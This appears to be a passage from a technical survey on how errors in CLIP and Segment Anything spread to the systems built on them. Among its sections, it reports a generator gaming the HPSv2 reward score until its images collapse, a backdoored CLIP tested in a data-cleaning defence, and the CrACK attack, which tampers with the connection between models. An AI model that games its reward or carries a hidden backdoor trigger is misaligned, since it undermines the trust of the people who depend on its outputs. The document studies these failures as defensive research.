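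In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also find that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, both misleading associations and the effects of having too few examples of some group. But fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected these biases, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Salman and colleagues' face experiment, the bias survived full fine-tuning when the new data had no men in it, and so no counterexamples to the link between men and old age. Full fine-tuning did remove the bias when Wang and Russakovsky changed the data, and also when Salman and colleagues did so in their yellow-square experiment. The warning that balanced data may not be enough applies to frozen encoders. Many systems built on CLIP keep its encoder frozen, so their developers can't count on a balanced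 dataset to remove CLIP's associations. Developers who fine-tune the whole encoder have a better chance if they know which bias to look for.

### Weights, web data or the language model

The most direct way to test whether a chat model's errors come from CLIP is to replace CLIP and retrain the chat model, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5. They used CLIPA, which has nearly the same architecture as OpenAI's encoder but different training data. When a written word was visible, CLIPA alone scored 74.76%, compared with 33.85% for OpenAI's encoder. The new chat model, however, scored 45.48%, lower than the original's 54.69%. It was also less accurate with the word covered, so the visible word lowered accuracy by a little over 40 points in both versions.

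A more robust encoder therefore did not produce a more robust chat model. One reason may be that the encoder's score depends on its summary of the whole image, while LLaVA uses the features of individual patches. Westerhoff and colleagues tested only one small language model and did not adjust the training settings for the new encoder, so their experiment does not rule out that a better encoder could help.

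Tong and colleagues raised the original LLaVA's score on MMVP from 5.5% to 13.4% by replacing CLIP with DINOv2, and to 18.7% by using a blend of three parts DINOv2 to one part CLIP, but the blend made LLaVA worse at following instructions. MMVP favours DINOv2 because they chose pictures for it that DINOv2 could tell apart. Even so, the higher scores show that CLIP contributed to LLaVA's errors.

Other changes to these chat models made a bigger difference than the choice of encoder. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and more varied training data than the original LLaVA. With the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder, it scored 24.7% on MMVP, compared with 6.0% for the original. Adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA-1.5 raised its score only to 31.3%.

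Shared web data and training methods can also produce the same error in models that have no weights in common. For example, written words in an image mislead the CLIP-type encoders from LAION, Meta and Google, though less than they mislead OpenAI's. A company that replaces OpenAI's CLIP with one of these encoders may reduce this error without getting rid of it.

The evidence that errors come from copied CLIP weights is strongest in systems that do little processing between CLIP's features and the answer. An image search engine that uses CLIP's own image and text features will repeat CLIP's errors with negation, and a linear classifier on CLIP's image features can mistake a written word for an object. In a chat model, the language model can correct some of these errors and add others, so a wrong answer about a picture does not by itself show that CLIP caused the error.

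## Segment Anything's everyday errors and how far fine-tuning corrects them

Even when no one is attacking it, SAM may fill in the gaps between the branches of a tree, miss an animal whose coat matches the ground, or outline only the bright part of an organ. Developers often fine-tune SAM to correct such errors, and some corrections work much better than others.

A small error in a mask can cause a large error when measuring a thin structure. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side, a blood vessel 10 pixels wide measures 12 pixels and its area in the image comes out 20% too large, though the mask still has a Dice score of 91 out of 100. A doctor who estimates the vessel's cross-sectional area from that width will overestimate it by 44% ($1.2^2 = 1.44$). A round organ 100 pixels across measures 102 pixels, so its area comes out only 4% too large ($1.02^2 \approx 1.04$). The same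 error can also make disease look milder. A vessel that narrows from 10 pixels to 5 has lost 50% of its width, but its mask narrows from 12 pixels to 7, a loss of 42%.

### Branching and low-contrast objects

Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, measured what makes an object hard for SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM to segment. They describe an object's shape by its *tree-likeness*, which they calculate in two ways. The simpler is the contour pixel rate (CPR), the share of an object's pixels that lie fewer than five pixels from the background. The rate is 0.8 for the 10-pixel-wide vessel, where four pixels on each side qualify, and about 0.15 for the round organ.

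The other calculation slides a square window over the mask. If a fraction $p$ of the window belongs to the object, its impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a uniform window and 0.5 for an even mixture. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the impurity over all windows $k$ pixels wide. The measure, called DoGD, is

$$\text{DoGD} = \sigma_{127} - \sigma_{3}$$

A dense net of branches looks similar in every large window but varies a lot between small ones, so a low DoGD indicates a tree-like object.

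*Textural separability* measures how much an object's texture differs from that of its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues extract simple texture features with the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet, then train a small classifier to distinguish the object's features from those just outside its edge. They use the classifier's test accuracy as the object's separability score.

The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with the IoU of the models' masks. A measure with a correlation of 1 or −1 would rank objects perfectly by how well the models outline them.

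| Measure | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CPR (high means tree-like) | −0.92 | −0.79 |
| DoGD (low means tree-like) | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Textural separability | not measured this way | 0.65 |

The correlations on real images overstate how well these measures predict the result for a single object. Before computing them, Zhang and colleagues averaged groups of 5 or 20 objects with similar scores, which removes much of the scatter. They also left antennas and wires out of the tree-likeness averages. The correlation with CPR was only −0.30 and −0.22 for those objects, perhaps because they vary little in tree-likeness.

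### Why SAM makes these errors

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM's training images contained few tree-like or low-contrast objects. They also think SAM relies heavily on texture and treats a dense network of branches as the surface of one solid object, which would explain why it fills in the gaps. To test the role of texture, they digitally repainted pictures of 484 everyday objects in a new texture, more strongly each time. SAM's masks got worse as the objects became harder to tell from their backgrounds by texture.

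The resolution of SAM's features may add to the problem. Each position in the encoder's feature grid covers a square 16 pixels wide, so every position along a 10-pixel-wide vessel also covers some background. But thin lines don't fully explain the errors, because SAM still did worse on more tree-like objects when Zhang and colleagues redrew all the branches in their synthetic images 9 pixels wide.

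Some errors come from the prompt. Ma, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Segment anything in medical images* that arteries and veins in a retinal image share the same bounding box. A better encoder cannot fix this, because the box doesn't indicate which of them the user wants.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with models trained for particular datasets and concluded that these weaknesses are specific to foundation models. The evidence for tree-like objects is mixed. On these objects, the correlation between CPR and IoU was −0.61 for IS-Net, a network trained from scratch on finely detailed objects. It was stronger for the largest SAM, at −0.76, but weaker for the two SAM 2 models, at −0.57 and −0.52. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion depends on a different comparison, in which IS-Net's score fell less steeply as objects became more tree-like.

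The case is stronger for low contrast. On photographs of wild deer, the correlation between separability and IoU averaged 0.32 for the SAM models and was −0.07 for a conventional network fine-tuned on such photographs. However, the conventional network's advantage may come from that relevant training data, so the comparison does not show that SAM's weights make the problem hard to correct.

### Blur, noise and bad weather

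Early tests suggested that SAM works well on poor-quality pictures. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of SAM*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to 100 pictures from SAM's own training set and found zoom blur the most harmful. They compared each mask with the one SAM produced for the clean picture, so a mask that was wrong in the same way both times would get a perfect score. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023), which also used driving scenes, likewise found SAM robust to most corruptions but not to blur.

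*SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023), by contrast, reports large drops in performance on surgical images under most of 18 types of corruption. These images are much less like SAM's training data, which may explain the difference.

SAM 3 is also sensitive to blur. *ActiveSAM* (2026) uses a frozen SAM 3 to label every pixel with a class. On one collection of everyday scenes, severe motion blur lowered ActiveSAM's mean IoU from 56.6 to 42.5. Two systems based on CLIP did far worse under all four corruptions tested, and averaged below 20 with severe noise. These scores also depend on naming the objects correctly, so they can't be compared with those from 2023.

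### Before and after fine-tuning

The table compares the original SAM with four models derived from it, each on the kind of picture it was designed for. The camouflage scores come from *SAM3-Adapter* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the medical scores from *Medical Image Segmentation with SAM-generated Annotations* (2024), and the last three rows from *RobustSAM* (Chen, Vong and colleagues, 2024).

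| Pictures | Descendant | Measure | SAM | Descendant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged animals | SAM-Adapter | Structure score | 0.783 | 0.883 |
| Six medical tasks, boxes | MedSAM | Dice | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Clear photographs, clicks | HQ-SAM | IoU | 82.95 | 84.48 |
| Real degraded photographs, clicks | RobustSAM | IoU | 30.56 | 37.17 |
| Real degraded photographs, boxes | RobustSAM | IoU | 88.08 | 89.58 |

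**Camouflage** is the clearest success for fine-tuning. SAM-Adapter, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?*, uses adapters to give SAM's frozen encoder extra information about fine detail. On another set of camouflaged objects, it raised the structure score from 0.684 to 0.847. Part of the gain may arise because SAM-Adapter is trained to find the hidden object, whereas SAM without a prompt has no information about which object the user wants. Xia and colleagues' attack still worked on a camouflage model of this kind, so correcting the error did not make the model secure.

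**Medical scans** give conflicting results. Ma and colleagues found that SAM came last on almost all of 86 medical tasks, and that MedSAM also did better on 60 more tasks with new datasets or new targets. For nasopharynx cancer, MedSAM's median Dice score was 87.8, which they report as a 52.3% improvement over SAM. But SAM already scored 91.3 on polyps in endoscopy images, which are colour pictures like those it was trained on.

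In the table's medical row, by contrast, SAM beat MedSAM on five of the six tasks when given boxes as prompts, once by 83.6 to 59.2. The two research groups may have drawn the boxes or prepared the scans differently, so a developer can't assume that MedSAM is better without testing it. In a third comparison, *SAMed-2* (2025), MedSAM beat SAM on tasks it had not trained on, which supports fine-tuning. But U-Net, an older type of network trained separately for each task, scored 68.79 on ten such tasks, close behind the best SAM descendant at 69.38.

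The amount of medical data also matters. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), an early study of 53 datasets, found that fine-tuning raised the average Dice score by only 4.39% for SAM's smallest model and 6.68% for its largest. MedSAM's results improved as Ma and colleagues increased its training set from 10,000 images to over a million. *LDFSAM* notes that moderately fine-tuned versions of SAM still struggle with small and low-contrast structures. Ma and colleagues say MedSAM also still struggles with branching vessels, because box prompts are ambiguous for them.

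**Fine boundaries** improve only slightly in these tests. *Segment Anything in High Quality* (2023) describes HQ-SAM, which adds parts to SAM's mask decoder. The 1.5-point gain in the table may understate the improvement at the edges, because edge errors barely change IoU on large objects. The extra pixel around the 100-pixel organ lowers it by only 4 points. But HQ-SAM still has difficulty with branching shapes. On Zhang and colleagues' synthetic images, the correlation between CPR and IoU was −0.93 for the largest SAM and −0.92 for the HQ-SAM built on it.

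Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness by fine-tuning SAM's mask decoder on up to 1,024 finely detailed objects. The average IoU rose, but the model still did worse on tree-like objects, even those it had trained on. Training on the most tree-like examples gave slightly worse results than training on randomly chosen ones.

Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but they kept the image encoder frozen, so their experiment shows only that retraining the decoder is not enough. Adapters inside the encoder, which they did not try, worked well for camouflage and might help here too.

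**Degraded photographs** remain hard to segment when the prompt is a click. RobustSAM keeps SAM's weights frozen and adds parts that learn to turn a degraded picture's features into those SAM produces for a clean one. On real photographs affected by problems such as low light, blur, rain and snow, it scored 6.6 points higher than SAM with clicks and 1.5 points higher with boxes. Giving the original SAM a box instead of clicks helped far more, raising its score by 57.5 points.

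RobustSAM's masks are more accurate than SAM's, but image degradation does not always reduce their accuracy less. On three datasets RobustSAM had not trained on, artificial degradation lowered SAM's IoU from 82.95 to 79.81 and RobustSAM's from 85.29 to 81.95. Each lost a little over three points, so RobustSAM's advantage was about as large on clean images as on degraded ones. On a dataset RobustSAM had trained on, it lost 1.2 points and SAM lost 2.1.

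Fine-tuning can also make SAM worse. When Chen, Vong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on degraded pictures, its IoU on the real photographs, using clicks as prompts, fell from 30.56 to 18.71, and its average precision on COCO fell from 50.02 to 13.21. They attribute such losses to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Retraining only the decoder was nearly as harmful on COCO.

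### What has changed with SAM 2 and SAM 3

Camouflage and medical images still cause trouble for the newer models. In Chen, Cao and colleagues' comparison, SAM 2 scored 0.429 on the camouflaged animals in the table, well below SAM's 0.783. An adapted version of SAM 2 scored 0.899, so the low score probably comes more from how SAM 2 selects what to outline than from missing information in its features. Their adapted SAM 3 scored 0.927.

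The paper gives no score for SAM 3 without an adapter. It reports that the model can typically find the hidden animal but often draws an incomplete outline, though in some of the paper's examples the model finds nothing useful.

On medical images, SAM 3's accuracy depends heavily on whether the user names the target or marks it on the image. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that the original SAM 3 gave inconsistent results with text prompts alone. Adding a box brought its Dice scores close to those of conventional medical models, and sometimes above them. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 produced no usable mask for the words "iris" and "sclera" on eye images. SAM 3 also did worse than SAM 2 when both received visual prompts, so a developer who upgrades may lose accuracy.

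Fine-tuning helps these models too. In *Medical SAM3*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM 3 on 33 medical datasets and report consistent gains across organs and types of scan. *SAMRI-3D* (2026) adapts SAM 2 to MRI scans. It averaged a Dice score of 79 on eight datasets it had not trained on, about the same as on those it had. An ordinary fine-tuned version of SAM 2 lost accuracy on the new datasets, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant with only eight datasets.

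SAM 3 often has more trouble labelling an object than outlining it. *TAG* (2026) describes a cushion that SAM 3 outlined almost perfectly, with an IoU of 93.2, but labelled "pillow". In another picture, SAM 3 discarded a vehicle because its confidence in the correct label was too low. When the researchers kept SAM 3's masks and supplied the correct categories, its mean IoU on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, rose by 47.2 points. More training on precise outlines would do little to correct these labelling errors.

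## Errors passed on through outputs: pipelines, labels and data filters

A system can repeat CLIP's or SAM's errors without containing any of their weights. It may take their outputs as input, learn from labels they produced, or train on pictures CLIP selected. Such a system can only inherit errors that appear in the outputs it receives, whereas copied weights also carry errors that nobody has triggered yet.

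### One model's output as another's input

In Grounded SAM, the detector Grounding DINO turns a phrase into a box, and SAM turns the box into a mask. SAM never receives the phrase, so it cannot detect when the box is around the wrong object.

If the detector is right on 90% of pictures and SAM draws a good mask for 95% of the correct boxes, the chain succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pictures. Out of every 100 pictures, 10 fail because the box is wrong and 4.5 because the mask is bad. SAM estimates the quality of each mask, so a developer could try to discard the bad ones. But even if that removed every bad mask, the developer would keep 95.5 masks out of every 100, and 10 of those would be clean masks of the wrong object, produced from wrong boxes.

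Published scores show the detector's influence. *Grounded SAM* (2024) reports an average precision of 48.7 across 25 varied image collections. Replacing SAM with HQ-SAM, which draws finer outlines, raised the average to 49.6 and changed no collection's score by more than 10 points. Using a larger version of the detector instead lowered the score on phones from 35.4 to 3.4 and raised the score on hands from 70.0 to 90.7. Two teams ran these tests, so differences in their settings may explain part of the gap.

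*What "Not" to Detect* (2025) points out that detectors such as Grounding DINO tend to draw a box even when the target is not in the picture. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) studied these false boxes, using descriptions such as "brown spot" for coffee leaf disease. Most of the fairly confident false boxes covered a large part of the picture, so discarding oversized boxes removed most of them. However, this rule would also discard a real target that fills the picture, and the user has to choose the size limit. Without such a check, a false box can cause errors in later steps. In one case in *Prompt-Driven Image Analysis with Multimodal Generative AI* (2025), a program that repaints whatever SAM outlines altered the wrong part of a picture.

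SAM can also be the weaker part of a pipeline. *RSPrompter* (2023) describes a test on aerial images that replaced a detector's boxes with correct ones. Average precision rose from 74.8 to 84.6 when a mask needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, but only from 51.5 to 52.6 when averaged over stricter thresholds as well. Correct boxes helped SAM find the right object but did little to make its outlines more precise.

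Crowded scenes are harder for both Grounding DINO and SAM. *Decoupling Continual Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested the two models in a chain, with the correct class names supplied for each picture. The chain scored 84% mean IoU on PASCAL VOC, where most pictures contain one or two classes, and 57% on the more varied ADE20K.

*VIGIL* (Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues, 2026) measured how an early error spreads through a longer chain of models. The system checks pictures in which an image generator has placed a product in a new scene. A language model lists the objects that should appear, SAM 3 outlines them in the original and generated pictures, and other models compare the two. The researchers drew boxes by hand for 100 pictures to find SAM 3's errors.

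| False alarms per picture | SAM 3 correct (52 pictures) | SAM 3 wrong (45 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 0.058 | 0.911 |
| Altered background | 0.288 | 0.800 |

If SAM 3 fails to outline an object, the system reports the object missing. The object also stays in what the system treats as background, where any difference looks like a change to the scene. SAM 3's errors did not significantly affect how many real faults the system found. Some pictures may be difficult for every model in the chain, so SAM 3 may not have caused the whole increase.

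SAM 3 can produce a mask directly from a phrase, so no box has to pass between two models, but it still makes errors. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports that SAM 3 sometimes outlined prominent objects unrelated to the question and occasionally produced masks on blank or pure-noise images. On aerial images, missed objects were a bigger problem than false detections. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) found that removing predictions for classes absent from the image improved scores by only about 1.5 to 2 points.

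### Tampering between models

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrACK*, attack the connection between models and leave the picture and the weights unchanged. Their main target is Trident, which labels every pixel by combining CLIP, SAM and DINO. Trident uses SAM to decide which patches of the picture belong together, then averages the CLIP and DINO features of those patches. If $F_i$ is SAM's features for patch $i$ and $W$ holds SAM's attention weights, the averaging matrix is

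$$A = \text{Norm}\big(W \odot \mathbf{1}[\cos(F_i, F_j) \ge \varepsilon]\big)$$

The bracket is 1 for pairs of patches that are similar enough and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and Norm rescales each row. The first stage of the attack changes $A$ to favour pairs of patches with dissimilar CLIP features, for example mixing sky with cars. The second stage replaces every predicted label with one whose text features are far from the original's.

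Trident's mean IoU, averaged over eight datasets, fell from 45.8 to 1.55. A comparison on one of those datasets, PASCAL VOC21, shows where the drop comes from.

| Change to Trident | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1 |
| Random matrix | 24.32 |
| First stage only | 15.0 |
| Random swap of labels | 4.14 |
| Second stage only | 4.1 |
| Matrix of zeros | 3.49 |
| Both stages | 2.8 |

Much of the damage follows directly from swapping the labels, which would ruin the score of any accurate system. SCLIP, another system in the test, changes CLIP's own attention and does not combine CLIP with a second model, yet its score also fell, from 40.1 to 1.01. This is evidence against the claim that the weakness lies in how the models are joined. Liu and colleagues argue that a consistency check would detect a matrix of zeros but not their subtler matrix, though they do not test such a check.

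The attacker must alter the code that joins the models or intercept the data passing between them. Someone with that much access could sabotage most software. Verifying the files for CLIP and SAM does not protect the code around them.

The corrupted features can also mislead another model. When Liu and colleagues used them to highlight parts of a picture for LLaVA, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present fell from 87.4% to 58.3%. Without Trident, LLaVA's accuracy was 86.9%.

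An ordinary pixel attack on CLIP lowered Trident's average only from 45.8 to 44.29. This is weak evidence that combining models makes them safer, because it was a simple ten-step attack. A stronger attack by Hu and colleagues, with the same budget and the same type of CLIP encoder, did far more damage to segmentation systems built on CLIP.

### Training on masks drawn by SAM

Drawing masks by hand is slow, so some developers use SAM to draw them, then train a smaller network, the *student*, on the results. Labels made by a model are called *pseudo-labels*.

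Whether the student copies an error depends on how regularly it occurs. Training teaches a network how often each label goes with each appearance. If SAM randomly mislabels 20% of the pixels in wide cracks, the student learns that such pixels are cracks with a probability of 0.8, and labels them correctly. If SAM misses 90% of the pixels in hairline cracks, the student learns a probability of 0.1 and treats them as background, and more pictures labelled by SAM would not correct this.

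Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *Boxes2Pixels*, trained student networks to find dirt and damage on wind turbine blades. People had drawn boxes around the defects in drone photographs, and SAM turned the boxes into masks. SAM often missed thin or faint defects and outlined shadows and stains instead. The researchers report that standard networks such as U-Net and SegFormer tended to learn these errors. Because the researchers had no hand-drawn masks for training, they could not measure how much better the same networks would have done with accurate labels.

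During training, the student model's prediction replaces SAM's label when SAM marks a pixel as background but the student gives a type of defect a probability above 0.9. This raised the share of defect pixels found from 62% to 81%. Some of the recovered defects were missing from SAM's labels because the people who drew the boxes had not boxed them. The correction can only add defect pixels to the labels, so it cannot remove a shadow that SAM outlined as damage.

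The table shows the student's mean IoU for the two types of defect. The two rows use different pictures, so only the change within each row matters.

| Labels used for testing | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| SAM's masks | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Hand-drawn masks | 58.3 | 65.2 |

A developer who tested only against SAM's masks would have thought the correction almost useless. The training and test labels contained the same errors, so a student model could not score higher by avoiding them.

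*CLISC* (2025) uses a longer chain, in which CLIP locates brain tumours, SAM outlines them and a 3D network learns from the masks. To limit accumulated errors, the method compares the trained network's masks with new ones from SAM and discards training examples where the two differ too much. Because the network learned from SAM's masks, an error that it reproduces closely could pass this check.

Rough masks can still be useful. *Not Quite Anything* (2025) reports that a 3D network learned the correct structure in medical scans as long as SAM 2's mask overlapped the right region. The paper describes the masks partly as a hint about where to look, so the result may not show that a student model can learn accurate outlines from inaccurate labels alone.

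### Training on labels from CLIP

When CLIP labels images, it uses some classes far too often and others too rarely. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found this imbalance on ImageNet and traced much of it to confusion between similar classes. Keeping only CLIP's most confident labels can make the imbalance worse, because CLIP may often be confident about some classes and rarely about others. A model trained on these labels is likely to favour the same classes as CLIP.

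A simple remedy is to take the same number of pictures for each class, choosing the best matches. *Unsupervised Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) does this and also combines labels from several versions of CLIP. Different versions do well on different classes, so the combined labels are more accurate.

Menghini, Delworth and Bach (2023), in *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP*, used CLIP's own labels to adapt it over several rounds. CLIP labelled some pictures, the researchers used them to train a few extra input vectors for CLIP, and the adapted CLIP labelled the pictures again. Each round started with new vectors so that old errors would not build up. Without human labels, this raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 15.2 points on tasks such as recognising flowers and satellite images. Accuracy rose on classes where CLIP had been weak, but stayed the same or fell on its best classes.

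One version selects more pictures for each class every round, until each class has an equal share of the whole set. This suits collections in which all classes are about equally common. If a set of scans had two classes, healthy and diseased, and 95% were healthy, this version would still select half the set as examples of disease in the last round.

### CLIP as a filter for training data

LAION and DataComp both used OpenAI's CLIP to choose image-text pairs from the web. LAION-400M required a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 between image and text, and the English part of LAION-5B required at least 0.28. DataComp's CLIP filter kept the top 30% of pairs by similarity. *LAION-5B* (2022) warns that this selection might exacerbate CLIP's biases.

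In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool to see what it removes. English made up 35.5% of the captions in a sample, and 48% of the English pairs passed. The filter keeps 30% of all pairs, so English makes up about 57% of what remains (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30). OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so CLIP's similarity score partly measures whether the model can interpret the caption's language.

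The filter also removed captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people more often than captions with other identity terms. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, face-analysis software counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removes a larger share of pictures from a group that already has fewer. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they used CLIP's features to sort faces by race, white people had by far the most pictures, but pictures of Black and Latino people passed the filter more often.

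These results depend on automatic guesses about gender and race. They also do not show that CLIP reacts to the people themselves, since pictures of some groups may come from websites with less accurate captions. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data receives fewer examples of those groups.

The filter also favours pictures with their captions written on them, because CLIP can match such a pair by reading the words, even if nothing else in the picture fits the text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) tested a remedy on LAION's data by removing every picture with detectable text before applying a CLIP filter, then training a new CLIP-type model on the remaining 107 million pairs. The paper reports that the model performed well without the usual bias towards written words. Developers can therefore remove a weakness inherited through data by changing the data,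 but they have to train a new model.

### CLIP as a score for generated images

Developers also use CLIP-type models to score images, then train generators to earn higher scores. HPSv2, for example, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which of two images people will prefer. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score of a generator trained on HPSv2 kept rising, but at around step 160 image quality collapsed and the colours became far too strong.

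The training method makes this worse. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and picture $i$ with score $r_i$ influences training in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 give values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, exactly the same as scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A tiny preference for brighter colours can therefore steer training as strongly as a large difference in quality. *Pref-GRPO* compares pictures in pairs instead, which kept the scores further apart and avoided the collapse.

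Training on UnifiedReward, a different scoring model, made pictures drift towards an unnaturally dark style. The problem is therefore not specific to CLIP, although the particular fault depends on the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that none of the widely used scores penalises malformed structures. Averaging several of these scores would not correct that fault.

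### A backdoored CLIP that cleaned a dataset

Errors do not always pass from one model to the next. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to remove backdoors from other classifiers, then tests what happens when CLIP itself has a backdoor.

The method starts with a classifier trained on a suspicious dataset. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, it computes

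$$S = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

once with CLIP's probability for the label and once with the classifier's, taken early in training. If someone has labelled a dog "aeroplane", CLIP might give that label a probability of 0.01, for a score of 4.6, while a correct label with a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.1. A high score from CLIP therefore suggests a false label. A very low score from the classifier is also suspicious, because networks learn to recognise a simple trigger unusually quickly. The method flags the top tenth of CLIP's scores and the bottom tenth of the classifier's. It then retrains the classifier to forget the flagged examples, using a set of cleaner ones to preserve its accuracy.

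Xu and colleagues tested three backdoored versions of CLIP. One had a different trigger from the dataset's, one had the same trigger but a different target class, and one had the same trigger and target class. After cleaning, CLIP's trigger worked on at most 0.6% of pictures given to the classifier, and the dataset's trigger worked on at most 0.1%.

When the triggers differed, CLIP's backdoor had little chance to spread, because CLIP classifies pictures without its trigger normally. Using the same trigger and target should be the hardest case for the method, since CLIP's predictions then match the false labels and its score does not flag the poisoned pictures. The classifier's own score still identified them. CLIP's predictions also guide the retraining on flagged pictures, which could reintroduce the backdoor, but they have only a fiftieth of the weight given to forgetting.

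The test used only a simple, fixed trigger in CLIP. The classifier's half of the check might miss a trigger that the classifier learned more slowly. The defence can also fail when CLIP is too inaccurate for the task. CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time on photographs of house numbers, barely better than guessing among ten digits. One of three attacks still succeeded on every picture after cleaning.

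### When one model can check another

A check by a second model fails when both models make the same mistake. Suppose the first model is wrong on 10% of pictures. If the second repeats the mistake on 5% of those pictures, 0.5% of all pictures pass with an undetected error, and if it repeats the mistake on 60% of them, 6% do. The check therefore depends less on the second model's overall accuracy than on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

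The second model also needs to work from the original picture and question. In Grounded SAM, SAM receives the detector's box and has no way to reject it. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) instead gives SAM 3 the picture and the name of a class, then checks whether SAM 3 finds an object where another detector reported one. If the detector reports a potted plant and SAM 3 finds none there, the system rejects the label. SAM 3 sometimes outlines unrelated objects, so its agreement with the detector is not fully reliable.

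*GroundCascade* (2026) compares two ways to check a model's answer when it locates a described item on a computer screen, using either a different model or a second attempt by the same model. The system first ran one model twice and accepted the answer if the two attempts agreed closely enough. This step accepted 117 of the system's 232 errors, and in 113 of those both attempts were wrong. Disagreement with a different model was a better sign of error. It ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about 81% of the time, compared with 72% for disagreement between the first model's two attempts.

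## How often systems with a shared encoder fail together

Someone who gets a wrong answer from one service can try another, but this doesn't help if the others fail on the same input. An input on which every system in a group fails is a *systemic failure*. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance. For $k$ systems with failure rates $f_1,\dots,f_k$, their measure is

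$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}$$

The denominator is the rate at which all the systems would fail together if their failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means they fail together no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose five systems each fail on 10% of inputs. If their failures are independent, all five fail on $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, of inputs. Now suppose the five share an encoder that causes 8 of the 10 percentage points of failure in each system, always on the same inputs. All five then fail together on about 8% of inputs, 8,000 times as often. Each system is still 90% accurate, so a developer who tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

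The ratio also depends on the number of systems in the group. With only two of these systems, the same encoder gives a ratio of about 8, although they still fail together on 8% of inputs. Ratios from groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and the rate of systemic failure matters as much as the ratio.

### What theory predicts

Sharing an encoder can make systems more likely to fail together, even if it doesn't make any failure certain. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers $k$ developers who each fine-tune an encoder independently. Let $q_B$ be the probability that a system built on encoder $B$ fails on a particular input. The probability that all $k$ systems fail is $\mathbb{E}[q_B^k]$ if they share an encoder and $(\mathbb{E}[q_B])^k$ if each has its own. The first probability is never smaller than the second.

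Suppose systems fail on a blurred picture 10% of the time with half of all encoders and 90% of the time with the other half. Five systems with separately chosen encoders all fail together about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), while five that share an encoder all fail together about 30% of the time. The average number of failures is the same, but sharing an encoder makes it more likely that either all five fail or none do. Repeating the fine-tuning generally can't fix a weakness that comes from the encoder.

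Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under two conditions on the rankings, some such algorithms are the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet when both firms use one, they hire worse people on average than if both had used their own judgement. This happens because the second firm often gets the runner-up from the ranking the first firm used, when a separate ranking might have found someone better.

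This result depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals can analyse the same scan without taking anything from each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to most vision systems. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

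### Experiments with shared encoders

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing parts makes systems fail on the same people. They started with simple models trained on credit and census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed together more often than models trained on different records from the same source, though their error rates were nearly identical.

In their experiment with CLIP, they trained two classifiers on photographs of celebrities, one to detect earrings and one to detect necklaces, and built the pair in three ways. They predicted that the ratio would be highest with a frozen CLIP and new heads, lower with fine-tuned copies of CLIP, and lowest with networks of the same architecture trained from scratch. Instead, the networks trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by the frozen CLIP and then the fine-tuned copies.

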